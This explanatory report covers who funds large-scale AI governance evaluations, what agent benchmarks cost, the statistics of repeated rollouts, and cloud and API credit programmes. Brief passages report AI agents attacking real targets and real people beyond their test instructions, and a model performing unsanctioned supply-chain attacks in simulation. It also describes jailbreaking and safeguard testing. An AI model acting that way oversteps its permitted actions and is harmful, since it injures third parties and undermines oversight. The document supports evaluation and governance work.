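# Funding and Computing Support for Large-Scale AI Governance Evaluations

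## What are large-scale AI governance evaluations, and who supports them?

An AI governance evaluation is a test of an AI system meant to inform a decision about its release, regulation or use. A developer may run one before selling a new model, a regulator may want one to check the developer's claims, and a hospital or ministry may consult the results before buying a system. Most of these tests cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A growing number cover AI agents, which are language models connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets them use tools and work through many steps on their own.

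Large-scale evaluations are those that cost tens of thousands of dollars or more in computing, staff or human participants. Many evaluations are cheaper, but at this scale many evaluators need outside support, some of which comes from the companies whose models they are testing.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation operating it. They define an audit as a systematic examination of a company's records, practices and technology by a qualified party, which assures outsiders that the company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. They judged that audits of leading AI developers, in the full sense they propose, did not yet exist. Outside testers mostly evaluate models.

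### The main kinds of test

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or could do harm itself. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The cheapest method is a set of written questions, but it has the known weakness that a model can beat experts on a biology quiz without being much use to a beginner at a laboratory bench.

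Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that gap directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They registered the design in advance and had independent adjudicators judge the outcomes. AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were either short or had ten participants or fewer. The trial is stronger evidence than any quiz, but it was slow, and the models it tested were already about half a year old when the results appeared in February 2026.

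Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold when someone attacks them. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, or retrain the model to remove them. Brundage and colleagues point out that the value of these tests depends heavily on the attackers' skill, so withstanding a weak team is little evidence that a model's protections work.

Agent benchmarks give an AI agent a fixed set of tasks and score what it completes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a well-known example from the American nonprofit evaluator METR, estimates the length of task an agent can finish about half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators need several rollouts (complete attempts) at each task. Testing four models on 100 tasks, with five rollouts per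 task for each model, takes 2,000 rollouts, some of which may run for hours.

Social-impact tests cover more diffuse harms. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, sort them into seven categories: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can test for bias by questioning the model, but they cannot measure the electricity used to train it or the pay of its data labellers unless the developer opens its records. Evaluation in the environmental and labour categories therefore often means disclosure by the developer, and it is limited more by access to information than by computing power.

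### One evaluation, from question to publication

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in 2026. The institute's account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), shows where such an evaluation uses resources.

The institute began by asking whether the new model would attack real targets outside a cybersecurity test. AI agents had done this in several incidents earlier that year, when their only instruction was to complete the test. Choosing such a question takes staff who know both the models and the threat, and somebody has to pay their salaries before any test exists. A funder can also shape the choice through an earmark, a condition that the money go to a named topic, group or product.

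The institute also needed access to the model, which was not yet on the market, so it depended on OpenAI to provide it. It ran the test with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. These filters block forbidden activity and would have hidden the actions the model attempted. Only the developer can grant this kind of access, so evaluators cannot buy it elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few get earlier or deeper access.

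To let the model act safely, the institute then used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so that an "attack" touches nothing real. Simulation needs engineers, as well as computing for both the simulating models and the model under test. The alternative, a secured environment with real software, also takes resources. In August 2026 the institute reported that agents with internet access in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a redesign of the tests. The work occupied several of the institute's teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and most evaluation could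 not resume until the start of October.

Evaluators incur computing costs when they run the test. Developers charge for a hosted model by the token, a piece of text a few letters long. For a model that evaluators download and run themselves, the usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one AI chip. The institute also ran the test on the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 for comparison, which added to the cost. Testing at this scale requires dedicated software. METR (2026) has released Hawk, a platform for running very large-scale evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit now uses it.

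A small computing budget slows evaluators down and can make a model look less capable than it is. If a run ends before the agent has finished, it counts as a failure, even though the agent might have succeeded with more time. The EU code therefore calls for budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It also calls for engineers to check the results for software bugs and stray refusals, which also make models look less capable. For most risks and methods, the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests.

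The final stage is publication. The institute released a summary and a technical report, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than the two older models. Evaluators outside government may have less freedom at this stage. Their access to unreleased models usually depends on confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers need to know about those terms to judge a published result. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every report cover six kinds of information, including who the evaluators were and what resources and access they had.

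### Who runs the tests

A first-party evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* classes about two-thirds of the evaluations in developers' published test reports as internal. The developer has the best access to the system and knows it best, but it also wants to release the product and gains financially from a good score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which investors move capital toward the models that score well, which gives developers more reason to train for the test. The paper simulates this loop to generate hypotheses, so it shows how the incentive could work but does not measure its size.

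A third-party evaluation is a test run by any organisation other than the model's developer. Nonprofits such as METR, universities and commercial testing firms all run them. A third party can still work with the developer. METR, for example, conducts some of its evaluations in partnership with the companies that make the models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

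Government evaluation bodies are also third parties, but taxpayers fund them and developers have given some of them unusually deep access. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. They still argue against relying mainly on governments for evaluations, because they think most states struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with the industry. They propose that private auditors do the evaluations while public authorities set the rules and punish negligence.

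These categories describe who runs a test, but someone else may have designed it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to develop an evaluation: a government builds it, a government works with a contractor, a third party builds it with a grant, or an AI company builds it. If an AI company runs a university's grant-funded bias test on its own model, it is conducting a first-party evaluation with a third-party test. Anyone tracing the influence of money has to look at both who designed the test and who ran it.

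### How results reach decisions

Developers usually publish evaluation results in a system card, a document that reports how they tested a model before release and what they found. Buyers and officials often rely on the card because repeating the tests would cost too much. Developers also use the results in their internal safety policies. Several leading developers have set capability thresholds, such as a given level of help with biological weapons, and have tied their release decisions to whether a model crosses them.

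In Europe the results also have legal weight, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter and does not list Meta.

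Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before placing it on the market, with all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. Signatories must support these evaluators by giving them adequate access, time and computing.

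American rules are less extensive. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the state's choices in implementing it as a precedent for other governments. In August 2026, the federal government finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News reported in September that the White House had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

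### Where the support comes from

Cloud and AI companies mostly give in-kind support, meaning computing, model access or staff time instead of money. A common form is the cloud credit, a prepaid allowance that the recipient can spend only on the donor's computing services. The value of these credits is stated at list price.

Public research agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, award grants and time on shared computers to researchers who propose projects. Evaluation projects compete for this support with every other use of AI in science.

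Government evaluation bodies employ their own testers and buy their own computing. Some also fund outside researchers.

Philanthropic foundations and donors pay for salaries, overheads and sometimes computing. For example, *Funders*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists general support and a $600,000 grant for a compute budget, both from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Private gifts can also pay for a regulator's tests. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, has funded two nonprofits to develop manipulation evaluations for the EU AI Office.

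### Two separate worries about money

One worry is that funding determines which questions evaluators ask. A participant from a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If enough backers reason that way, the published record will contain many sound tests on some subjects and almost none on others. This is a selection effect, a skew that comes from which studies people run or release. It can occur without bad faith, and even without donors who prefer certain subjects. METR, for example, warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some new models late and skip others entirely.

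The other worry is that funding biases evaluators' findings. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when a financial or other tie could bias its judgement, whether or not it does. Brundage and colleagues see potential conflicts because evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A tester who hopes to receive the next model early has a reason to stop probing sooner or to word a finding gently. Showing that such a conflict changed the results requires separate evidence.

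Bias and selection effects call for different evidence. A second team with independent funding may expose bias by repeating a published test and checking whether the result changes. Repetition cannot reveal a selection effect, because it covers only the tests that were published. An investigator has to compare those tests with a list of tests that could have been run. A developer that controls publication can cause a selection effect by blocking an unwelcome report, or bias by getting its wording softened.

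Funding that makes evaluators less dependent on AI developers can still leave gaps in what they test. A foundation with no stake in any AI company might pay only for tests of weapons risk, leaving little evidence about bias and labour. If a developer paid for a neglected privacy test, it would fill a gap, but readers would have to ask whether the payment affected the result.

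## What does it cost to run evaluations at scale?

The cost of an agent benchmark depends mainly on how many rollouts it needs and how much computing each one uses. A rough formula is:

> Cost = models × tasks × scaffolds × repeats × (tokens × token price + GPU-hours × GPU price) + grading + human baselines + task construction

The first four terms multiply to give the number of rollouts, so doubling any one of them doubles the cost of running the test. For example, testing four models on 100 tasks with five attempts each takes 2,000 rollouts with one scaffold and 4,000 with two. The brackets contain the cost of a single rollout. For a hosted model, this is token fees, plus GPU time if the task itself involves heavy computing, such as training another model.

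Evaluators pay to grade every rollout, but they can build the tasks and measure human performance once, then reuse both until the tasks become too easy. The formula leaves out the salaries of the people who run the test and assumes the model is commercially available.

### What a rollout costs

The most detailed public record comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that the project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or roughly $1.84 each, with nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. At this price, the 2,000 rollouts above would cost about $3,700.

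Costs varied widely around the average. Running one agent on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, averaged over $450. Much of the variation came from token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, compared with 10 cents and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project.

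The choice of scaffold also affects cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 cost $171 to run in the SeeAct scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in BrowserUse, with accuracy only two percentage points apart. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of how scaffolds affect cost, but the models also differ, so the ninefold gap cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone. Evaluators also can't simply choose the cheaper scaffold. Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, so a test with only one of them would have favoured one company.

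More recent prices are similar. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost in June 2026 to run three leading models once through each of five agent benchmarks. The cheapest combination was Gemini 3.1 Pro on Commit0 (54 coding tasks), at $64, and the most expensive was Claude 5 on SWE-bench Multimodal (517 software problems), at $2,270. The 15 combinations cost about $11,500 in total, or $2.22 for each of the 5,208 rollouts.

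*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) has the widest collection of cost figures. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study evaluation, published the article in April on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The article converts GPU time to dollars at $2.50 an hour for an H100, a high-end AI chip, and $1.50 an hour for the less powerful A10.

| Test | What the cost covers | Cost | Source |
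|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model, 42 sets of questions | $85–$10,926 in fees, or 540–4,200 GPU-hours for open models | Hugging Face |
| HAL | Nine models, nine agent benchmarks, one attempt per task | About $40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Five agent benchmarks (June 2026) | One model, one benchmark | $64–$2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| RE-Bench | One agent, seven research-engineering tasks | $140–$840 in GPU time | Hugging Face |
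| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

Evaluations could be expensive even before they tested agents. HELM, a Stanford University project that compared 30 language models in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a later count of HAL's costs, about $46,000 for 242 runs. Ndzomga is one of HAL's authors and took the costs from the leaderboard's own records, which had grown since the original paper, so the article is wrong to call the count an independent reproduction. The agreement between the two totals shows that the bookkeeping is consistent, but not that another team would have paid the same.

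Running MLE-bench requires paying for both GPU time and model inference. The agent has 24 hours on an A10 GPU for each of the 75 competitions, in which it trains its own models. That takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700. OpenAI's o1-preview also used about 127 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which roughly doubled the cost. Comparing six models with three attempts each would cost close to $100,000.

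### Grading, human baselines and new tasks

Coding tasks often come with automatic checks that cost almost nothing to run, but open-ended work needs a judge. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and a language model grades the attempts against 8,316 criteria. Running OpenAI's o1 as the agent costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all, and grading with the cheaper o3-mini adds $1,320. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent. At about $475 per rollout with o3-mini as the judge, 2,000 rollouts would cost $950,000, compared with $3,700 at HAL's average.

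Human baselines show how an agent compares with skilled people. METR's RE-Bench gives agents and human experts the same research-engineering tasks, each with up to eight hours and one to six H100s. The cost in the table covers only the agent's GPU time, not its tokens or the 71 attempts by human experts that serve as the baseline. Those attempts could have taken up to 568 hours, which would be worth almost $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, far more than a single pass by an agent. The baseline becomes cheaper per model as METR reuses it.

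Task construction is the hardest cost to estimate because benchmark developers rarely publish what they spent. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this cost will grow. In their model, a task separates good systems from slightly better ones only when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best systems can do. As systems improve, evaluators must replace easy tasks with harder ones, which fewer people can write. An increase in cost is plausible, since regulators learn very little from a test that every new model passes. But Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise ever more steeply with difficulty, without estimating the curve from real benchmark budgets.

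Engineering takes time as well. Before HAL built its shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Mistakes can waste a whole run. The team had already paid for rollouts with one customer-service scaffold when it found that the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test itself, and it had to discard the results.

### What repeats can and cannot fix

Most of these costs cover a single attempt at each task, so the scores depend a lot on chance. Suppose an agent passes 25 of 50 tasks. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically falls from its true value, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 36% to 64%. If a regulator had set a limit of 60%, they could not tell from this test whether the agent was above or below it.

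Part of the error comes from the choice of tasks, since another 50 might have been easier. The rest comes from the agent, which may fail a task that it usually solves. For n tasks with k attempts at each, the standard error is:

> √((B + W/k) ÷ n)

B is the variance in the agent's chance of success between tasks, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Adding tasks reduces the error from both, while repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from W.

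If the agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 25 tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 25, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09, which gives the same 7-point error for one attempt per task. Eight attempts per task reduce the error to 5.9 points, and further attempts could never bring it below 5.7. Running 400 different tasks once each would use the same computing budget and reduce the error to 2.5 points, but somebody would have to write 350 more tasks.

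Repeats help most when the agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. If the agent had an even chance on every task, B would be zero, and eight attempts per task would give the same 2.5-point error as the extra tasks. Repeats would not reduce the error at all if the agent always solved half the tasks and always failed the rest. An evaluator who cares only about these 50 tasks, perhaps because they are the exact jobs a hospital wants done, can ignore B. In the example with 90% and 10% chances, eight attempts would then cut the error from 4.2 points to 1.5.

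Repeated runs are also worth paying for because they show how consistently an agent succeeds. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% if it has to succeed eight times out of eight. Buyers of an agent need to know about that difference. In a safety test, rare failures may matter most, because a safeguard that fails once in eight attempts offers little protection.

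Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts per task would have raised the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight attempts per task would also raise the cost of running PaperBench on one agent from $9,500 to $76,000. By April 2026, HAL had paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

Neither repeats nor extra tasks can remove the influence of the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this influence in 30,859 rollouts from 22 benchmarks. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things under comparison. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, it is:

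> Reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S is the variance from models that suit particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are t and s. As t grows, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero, but S/s doesn't change.

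In their data, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. By contrast, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for rankings meant to hold across many kinds of task. The estimates are rough because the nine benchmarks from HAL had only two or three scaffolds each.

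A governance body deciding whether to approve one finished product can test it with its own scaffold and spend the budget on tasks. If the body wants to know what a model could do no matter who uses it, it has to pay for tests with several scaffolds, because results from a single scaffold may reflect that scaffold as much as the model.

### Running a smaller test

Evaluators can save money by leaving out tasks that add little information. The savings are large for static tests, in which a model only answers questions. Hugging Face cites work by Perlitz and colleagues that cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A well-chosen sample can stand in for the full test because many of the questions separate the same strong models from the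 same weak ones.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks that can be cut. Most start with only dozens or hundreds, and results on one task poorly predict results on another. In the eight benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30, where 1 would mean that agents always ranked the same way. A sample of tasks that works for one scaffold may also fail for another. Each remaining task still needs a full rollout, so it costs as much to run as before.

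Ndzomga's solution is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for school and aptitude tests. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information the task gives about their ability is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is highest when p is one half and zero when every agent passes or every agent fails, because the results then show no difference between agents.

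The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Hugging Face describes this as a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times, but the percentages work out at about 1.8 to 3.3 times. The short and full versions ranked agents similarly, with an average correlation of 0.94. Full scores were harder to predict, and the best methods explained between 54% and 90% of their variation, depending on how much the new agents differed from the old ones.

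That is a serious limitation for governance, because a developer that has promised not to release a model above some capability threshold needs to know the model's score, not just its rank on a leaderboard. Ndzomga advises against the filter when evaluators need to make absolute claims about capability. The filter also discards the tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed, where a dangerous new ability might first appear. The savings are also delayed, since evaluators need five to ten full runs before they know which tasks to keep.

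Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of each rollout instead. Their software monitors an agent and stops it once the outcome looks clear, for example when it keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error. They trained the software on more than 21,000 finished rollouts and tested it each time on an agent absent from the training data. On three benchmarks, it cut 13% to 26% of the agents' steps and predicted the outcome correctly in 89% to 97% of cases. Agents' pass rates changed by one or two percentage points on average. Evaluators can combine this method with a shorter task list. It suits tests of success better than tests of conduct, because an agent that has solved its task may still do something harmful in the steps that the software cuts off.

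Hugging Face found no general way to compress tests in which the agent trains models. OpenAI offers a cheaper version of PaperBench that costs about $4,200, but it saves money by never running the agent's code, so it can check only whether the agent wrote a plausible replication and not whether it works.

### Falling prices and rising bills

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could match that score for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and less than fivefold a year after two years.

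These figures track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, but evaluators can seldom choose which model to test. To evaluate a new model, they must run it and pay whatever its developer charges. Falling prices help them more with supporting models, such as those that grade answers or play a customer talking to an agent, where last year's level of ability may be good enough.

Prices for individual models fall much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that existing models became only about 7% cheaper per token each year. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, entirely because better models came on sale at similar prices. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell. However, Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and for a small share of the relevant models,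 so this does not refute Epoch AI's result.

Newer models use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combines token prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the leading model needs a hundred times as many, the total cost still rises tenfold. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or increased. The figures for the best models are the least certain, because only a handful of models set records on each benchmark.

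Later prices suggest that the cost of running the same agent test has not kept rising so steeply, but has not collapsed either. In HAL's records, the median cost of SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software problems, was $3.26 per problem. In June 2026, the three leading models that Shi and colleagues list cost between $1.43 and $1.87 per problem on the full set of 500. On GAIA, a test of general assistance, the median in HAL was $140 for the whole benchmark, and the three newer models cost $122, $297 and $1,305. The comparison is loose because the scaffolds were different and HAL's medians include some cheap models.

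But evaluators move on to longer tasks as models master the short ones, so time becomes a constraint as well as money. According to The Information, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a conference panel that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely, and that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. Runs of several weeks would use up most or all of the EU code's 20 business days for an evaluation. HAL cut its running time from weeks to hours by spreading rollouts over hundreds of virtual machines, but extra machines cannot shorten a single task that takes an agent three weeks.

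## How do cloud credits and free model access work?

Cloud and AI companies cover some of these costs for outside evaluators. Cloud credits pay for rented computing, and API credits pay for the tokens used when software sends requests to one AI developer's models through its interface (API). Developers also give some evaluators free tokens or early access to models not yet on sale.

### Applying for and spending a cloud credit

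Applicants usually write a short proposal and estimate its cost with the provider's price calculator. Google asks for both in its *Application guidelines* and usually decides within six to eight weeks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes 90 to 120 days. Either wait is too long for an evaluator who learns of a new model a month before its release.

According to AWS's *Proposal preparation*, the company looks for clear outcomes and milestones but also considers how well its services fit the project. On a form for sustainability research, AWS asked applicants how they might use its cloud after the grant ended. AWS is open about its commercial motive, and its terms describe the credits as "merely" a way "to provide an incentive to use our Services".

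AWS research credits expire after a year. Recipients cannot sell or transfer them, and AWS can cancel them at any time. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* sets similar rules and also requires recipients to activate their credits within 60 days of the project's start date. AWS requires a credit card and charges it for anything the credits don't cover, so an evaluator may owe money if an agent runs longer than planned.

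Unless AWS agrees otherwise, its credits do not cover Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for hiring people to do small online tasks, so they cannot pay for human graders or baselines recruited there. They also exclude the upfront fees for long-term plans, which offer lower prices in return for a commitment. Research credits pay only for "on-demand" machines, at the standard hourly price, and "spot" machines, which are cheaper but can be taken back by AWS at short notice. Spot machines suit short rollouts that can be restarted, but an interruption 20 hours into a 24-hour task could waste the whole run unless the scaffold saves the agent's progress.

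AWS also requires recipients to get its written consent before they say anything publicly about the credits, which makes it harder to report an evaluator's resources in the way that *Audit Cards* proposes. Google, by contrast, asks researchers to acknowledge its credits in their publications. If the work is for a government body, the AWS recipient must tell that body how much AWS is giving, pass on the full value as a discount, and make sure the credits do not improperly influence its objectivity.

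AWS also requires recipients to keep confidential anything they learn about its services by using them, including information about security. Read literally, the clause could cover the results of testing Amazon's own models on AWS. It has no exception for research, so an evaluator planning such a test would be wise to get permission to publish before starting.

### What a credit is worth

Suppose a provider gives an evaluator $100,000 in credits. The evaluator uses 70% of them before they expire, and could have rented the same computing elsewhere at 40% below list price. The credits are worth what the evaluator would otherwise have paid:

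> Value to the evaluator = $100,000 × 0.70 × (1 − 0.40) = $42,000

The cost to the provider depends on its margin, the share of the list price that remains after it has paid to supply the computing. With a margin of 50%:

> Cost to the provider = $100,000 × 0.70 × (1 − 0.50) = $35,000

The provider can therefore announce a gift of $100,000 that costs it about a third of that. But the evaluator may be better off with credits than with cash, since a $35,000 grant would buy only $35,000 of computing from the cheaper supplier. Credits deliver more computing than cash of the same cost whenever the provider's margin is larger than the discount available elsewhere. If other suppliers charged 60% below list, the credits would be worth only $28,000, and cash would be better. Cash would also be better for an evaluator that mainly lacks staff, because credits can't pay salaries.

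The evaluator saves $42,000 if it would have bought the computing anyway. If it would otherwise have run a smaller test, the extra runs may be worth less to it than their market price. The provider's cost would be below $35,000 if the machines would otherwise have been idle, and up to $70,000 if the provider had to turn away customers willing to pay full price. Donating computing therefore costs the provider most when AI chips are scarce, which is also when evaluators find it hardest to get them elsewhere.

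When the credits run out, the evaluator has to pay the provider's prices or move elsewhere. Moving takes engineering time because each cloud has its own systems for storing data, scheduling work and controlling access. Two weeks of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $8,000 and reduce the value of the credits to $34,000. If the evaluator stayed and used the same amount of computing, it would pay $70,000 a year instead of $42,000, so moving would pay for itself in under four months. The expense alone would not keep this evaluator with its donor, but a small team may have more trouble sparing an engineer for two weeks while it has tests to run.

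### The main company programmes

**Microsoft** started Accelerating Foundation Models Research in April 2023. The program supported 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, according to Microsoft's *AI for all*. Its call for proposals, *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (Microsoft Research, 2023), offered up to $20,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and access to OpenAI models such as GPT-4. Suggested topics included "How should we evaluate foundation models?" as well as bias, misinformation and environmental effects. Recipients had about four months to spend the credits. Under the conditions in *How to apply* (Microsoft Research, 2023), projects could use the OpenAI models only for approved purposes. Microsoft chose the winners internally and gave no feedback.

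The programme has ended, according to Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Microsoft Research's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* describes the programme's successor, a set of projects on AI agents. It lists 12 projects, including a Stanford study of the risks that arise when agents work together, but also work on robots and supply chains. Each project pairs a university researcher with one from Microsoft, which gives the university team access to expertise that credits don't provide but also puts an employee of the donor on the research team.

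**Amazon** has two relevant programmes. AWS Cloud Credit for Research gives students up to $5,000 and sets no upper limit for university staff. One of its stated purposes is to help researchers test whether to move their work to the cloud. The Amazon Research Awards combine credits with cash, so they are more useful for evaluations that need staff. University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025) puts the typical award at $70,000 to $80,000 in cash, plus credits capped at $40,000 to $250,000, depending on the topic. Amazon keeps no rights to the resulting work.

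That round supported 70 researchers, according to Amazon Science's *Fall 2025 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*, and its topics included AI agents and AI for information security. The spring 2026 round, advertised in University at Albany's *Amazon Science*, also invited work on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Neither programme is specifically for evaluations.

**Google** offers cloud credits for research in any field, with up to $5,000 for faculty, postdoctoral researchers and staff of nonprofit laboratories, and $1,000 for PhD students. Its separate Gemini Academic Program provides API credits and higher usage limits for Gemini models. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists "Evaluations and benchmarks" first among its research interests and mentions tests of factuality, safety and reasoning. Google can withdraw this support at its discretion. It still offered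 the program in June 2026, according to a copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

**NVIDIA**, which makes most AI chips, gives academics computing time directly. Its March 2026 *Call for Proposals* offers up to 30,000 hours on H100 chips, worth $75,000 at the $2.50 an hour Hugging Face used in its cost estimates. The call's themes include jailbreaks, data theft and other attacks on models and agents. Recipients can use only eight chips at once and lose any hours left after six months. To use all 30,000 hours, they would have to keep all eight chips running about 86% of the time, so a team that started a month late could not use the full award.

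NVIDIA also requires projects that use AI models to include its own models, such as Nemotron, wherever possible. Evaluators can run other open models on the same chips, but they can't use their computing hours for tokens on closed models such as Claude. To compare the leading commercial models, they need another source of support.

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, and Anthropic's usual award is also $1,000 (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*). At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, $1,000 buys about 540 rollouts, enough to test one model on 100 tasks with five attempts at each. The same amount would pay for roughly a tenth of one PaperBench run.

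OpenAI's research interests include fairness, social impact, misuse and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Anthropic supports only the safety and alignment topics it considers high priority, so a study of bias may qualify for OpenAI's credits but not Anthropic's. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants then wait another four to six weeks, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic receives thousands of applications, reviews them on the first Monday of each month, and does not explain its rejections.

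In 2024 Anthropic also offered money for new tests. It announced the initiative on 1 July, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024). The priorities appear in The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*:

- tests for its AI Safety Levels, the company's scale of risk, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, model autonomy, other national security risks and social manipulation;
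- broader measures of advanced capabilities and safety, such as whether a model can recognise harmful outputs; and
- tools for building evaluations, including software for experts who can't code and controlled trials with thousands of participants.

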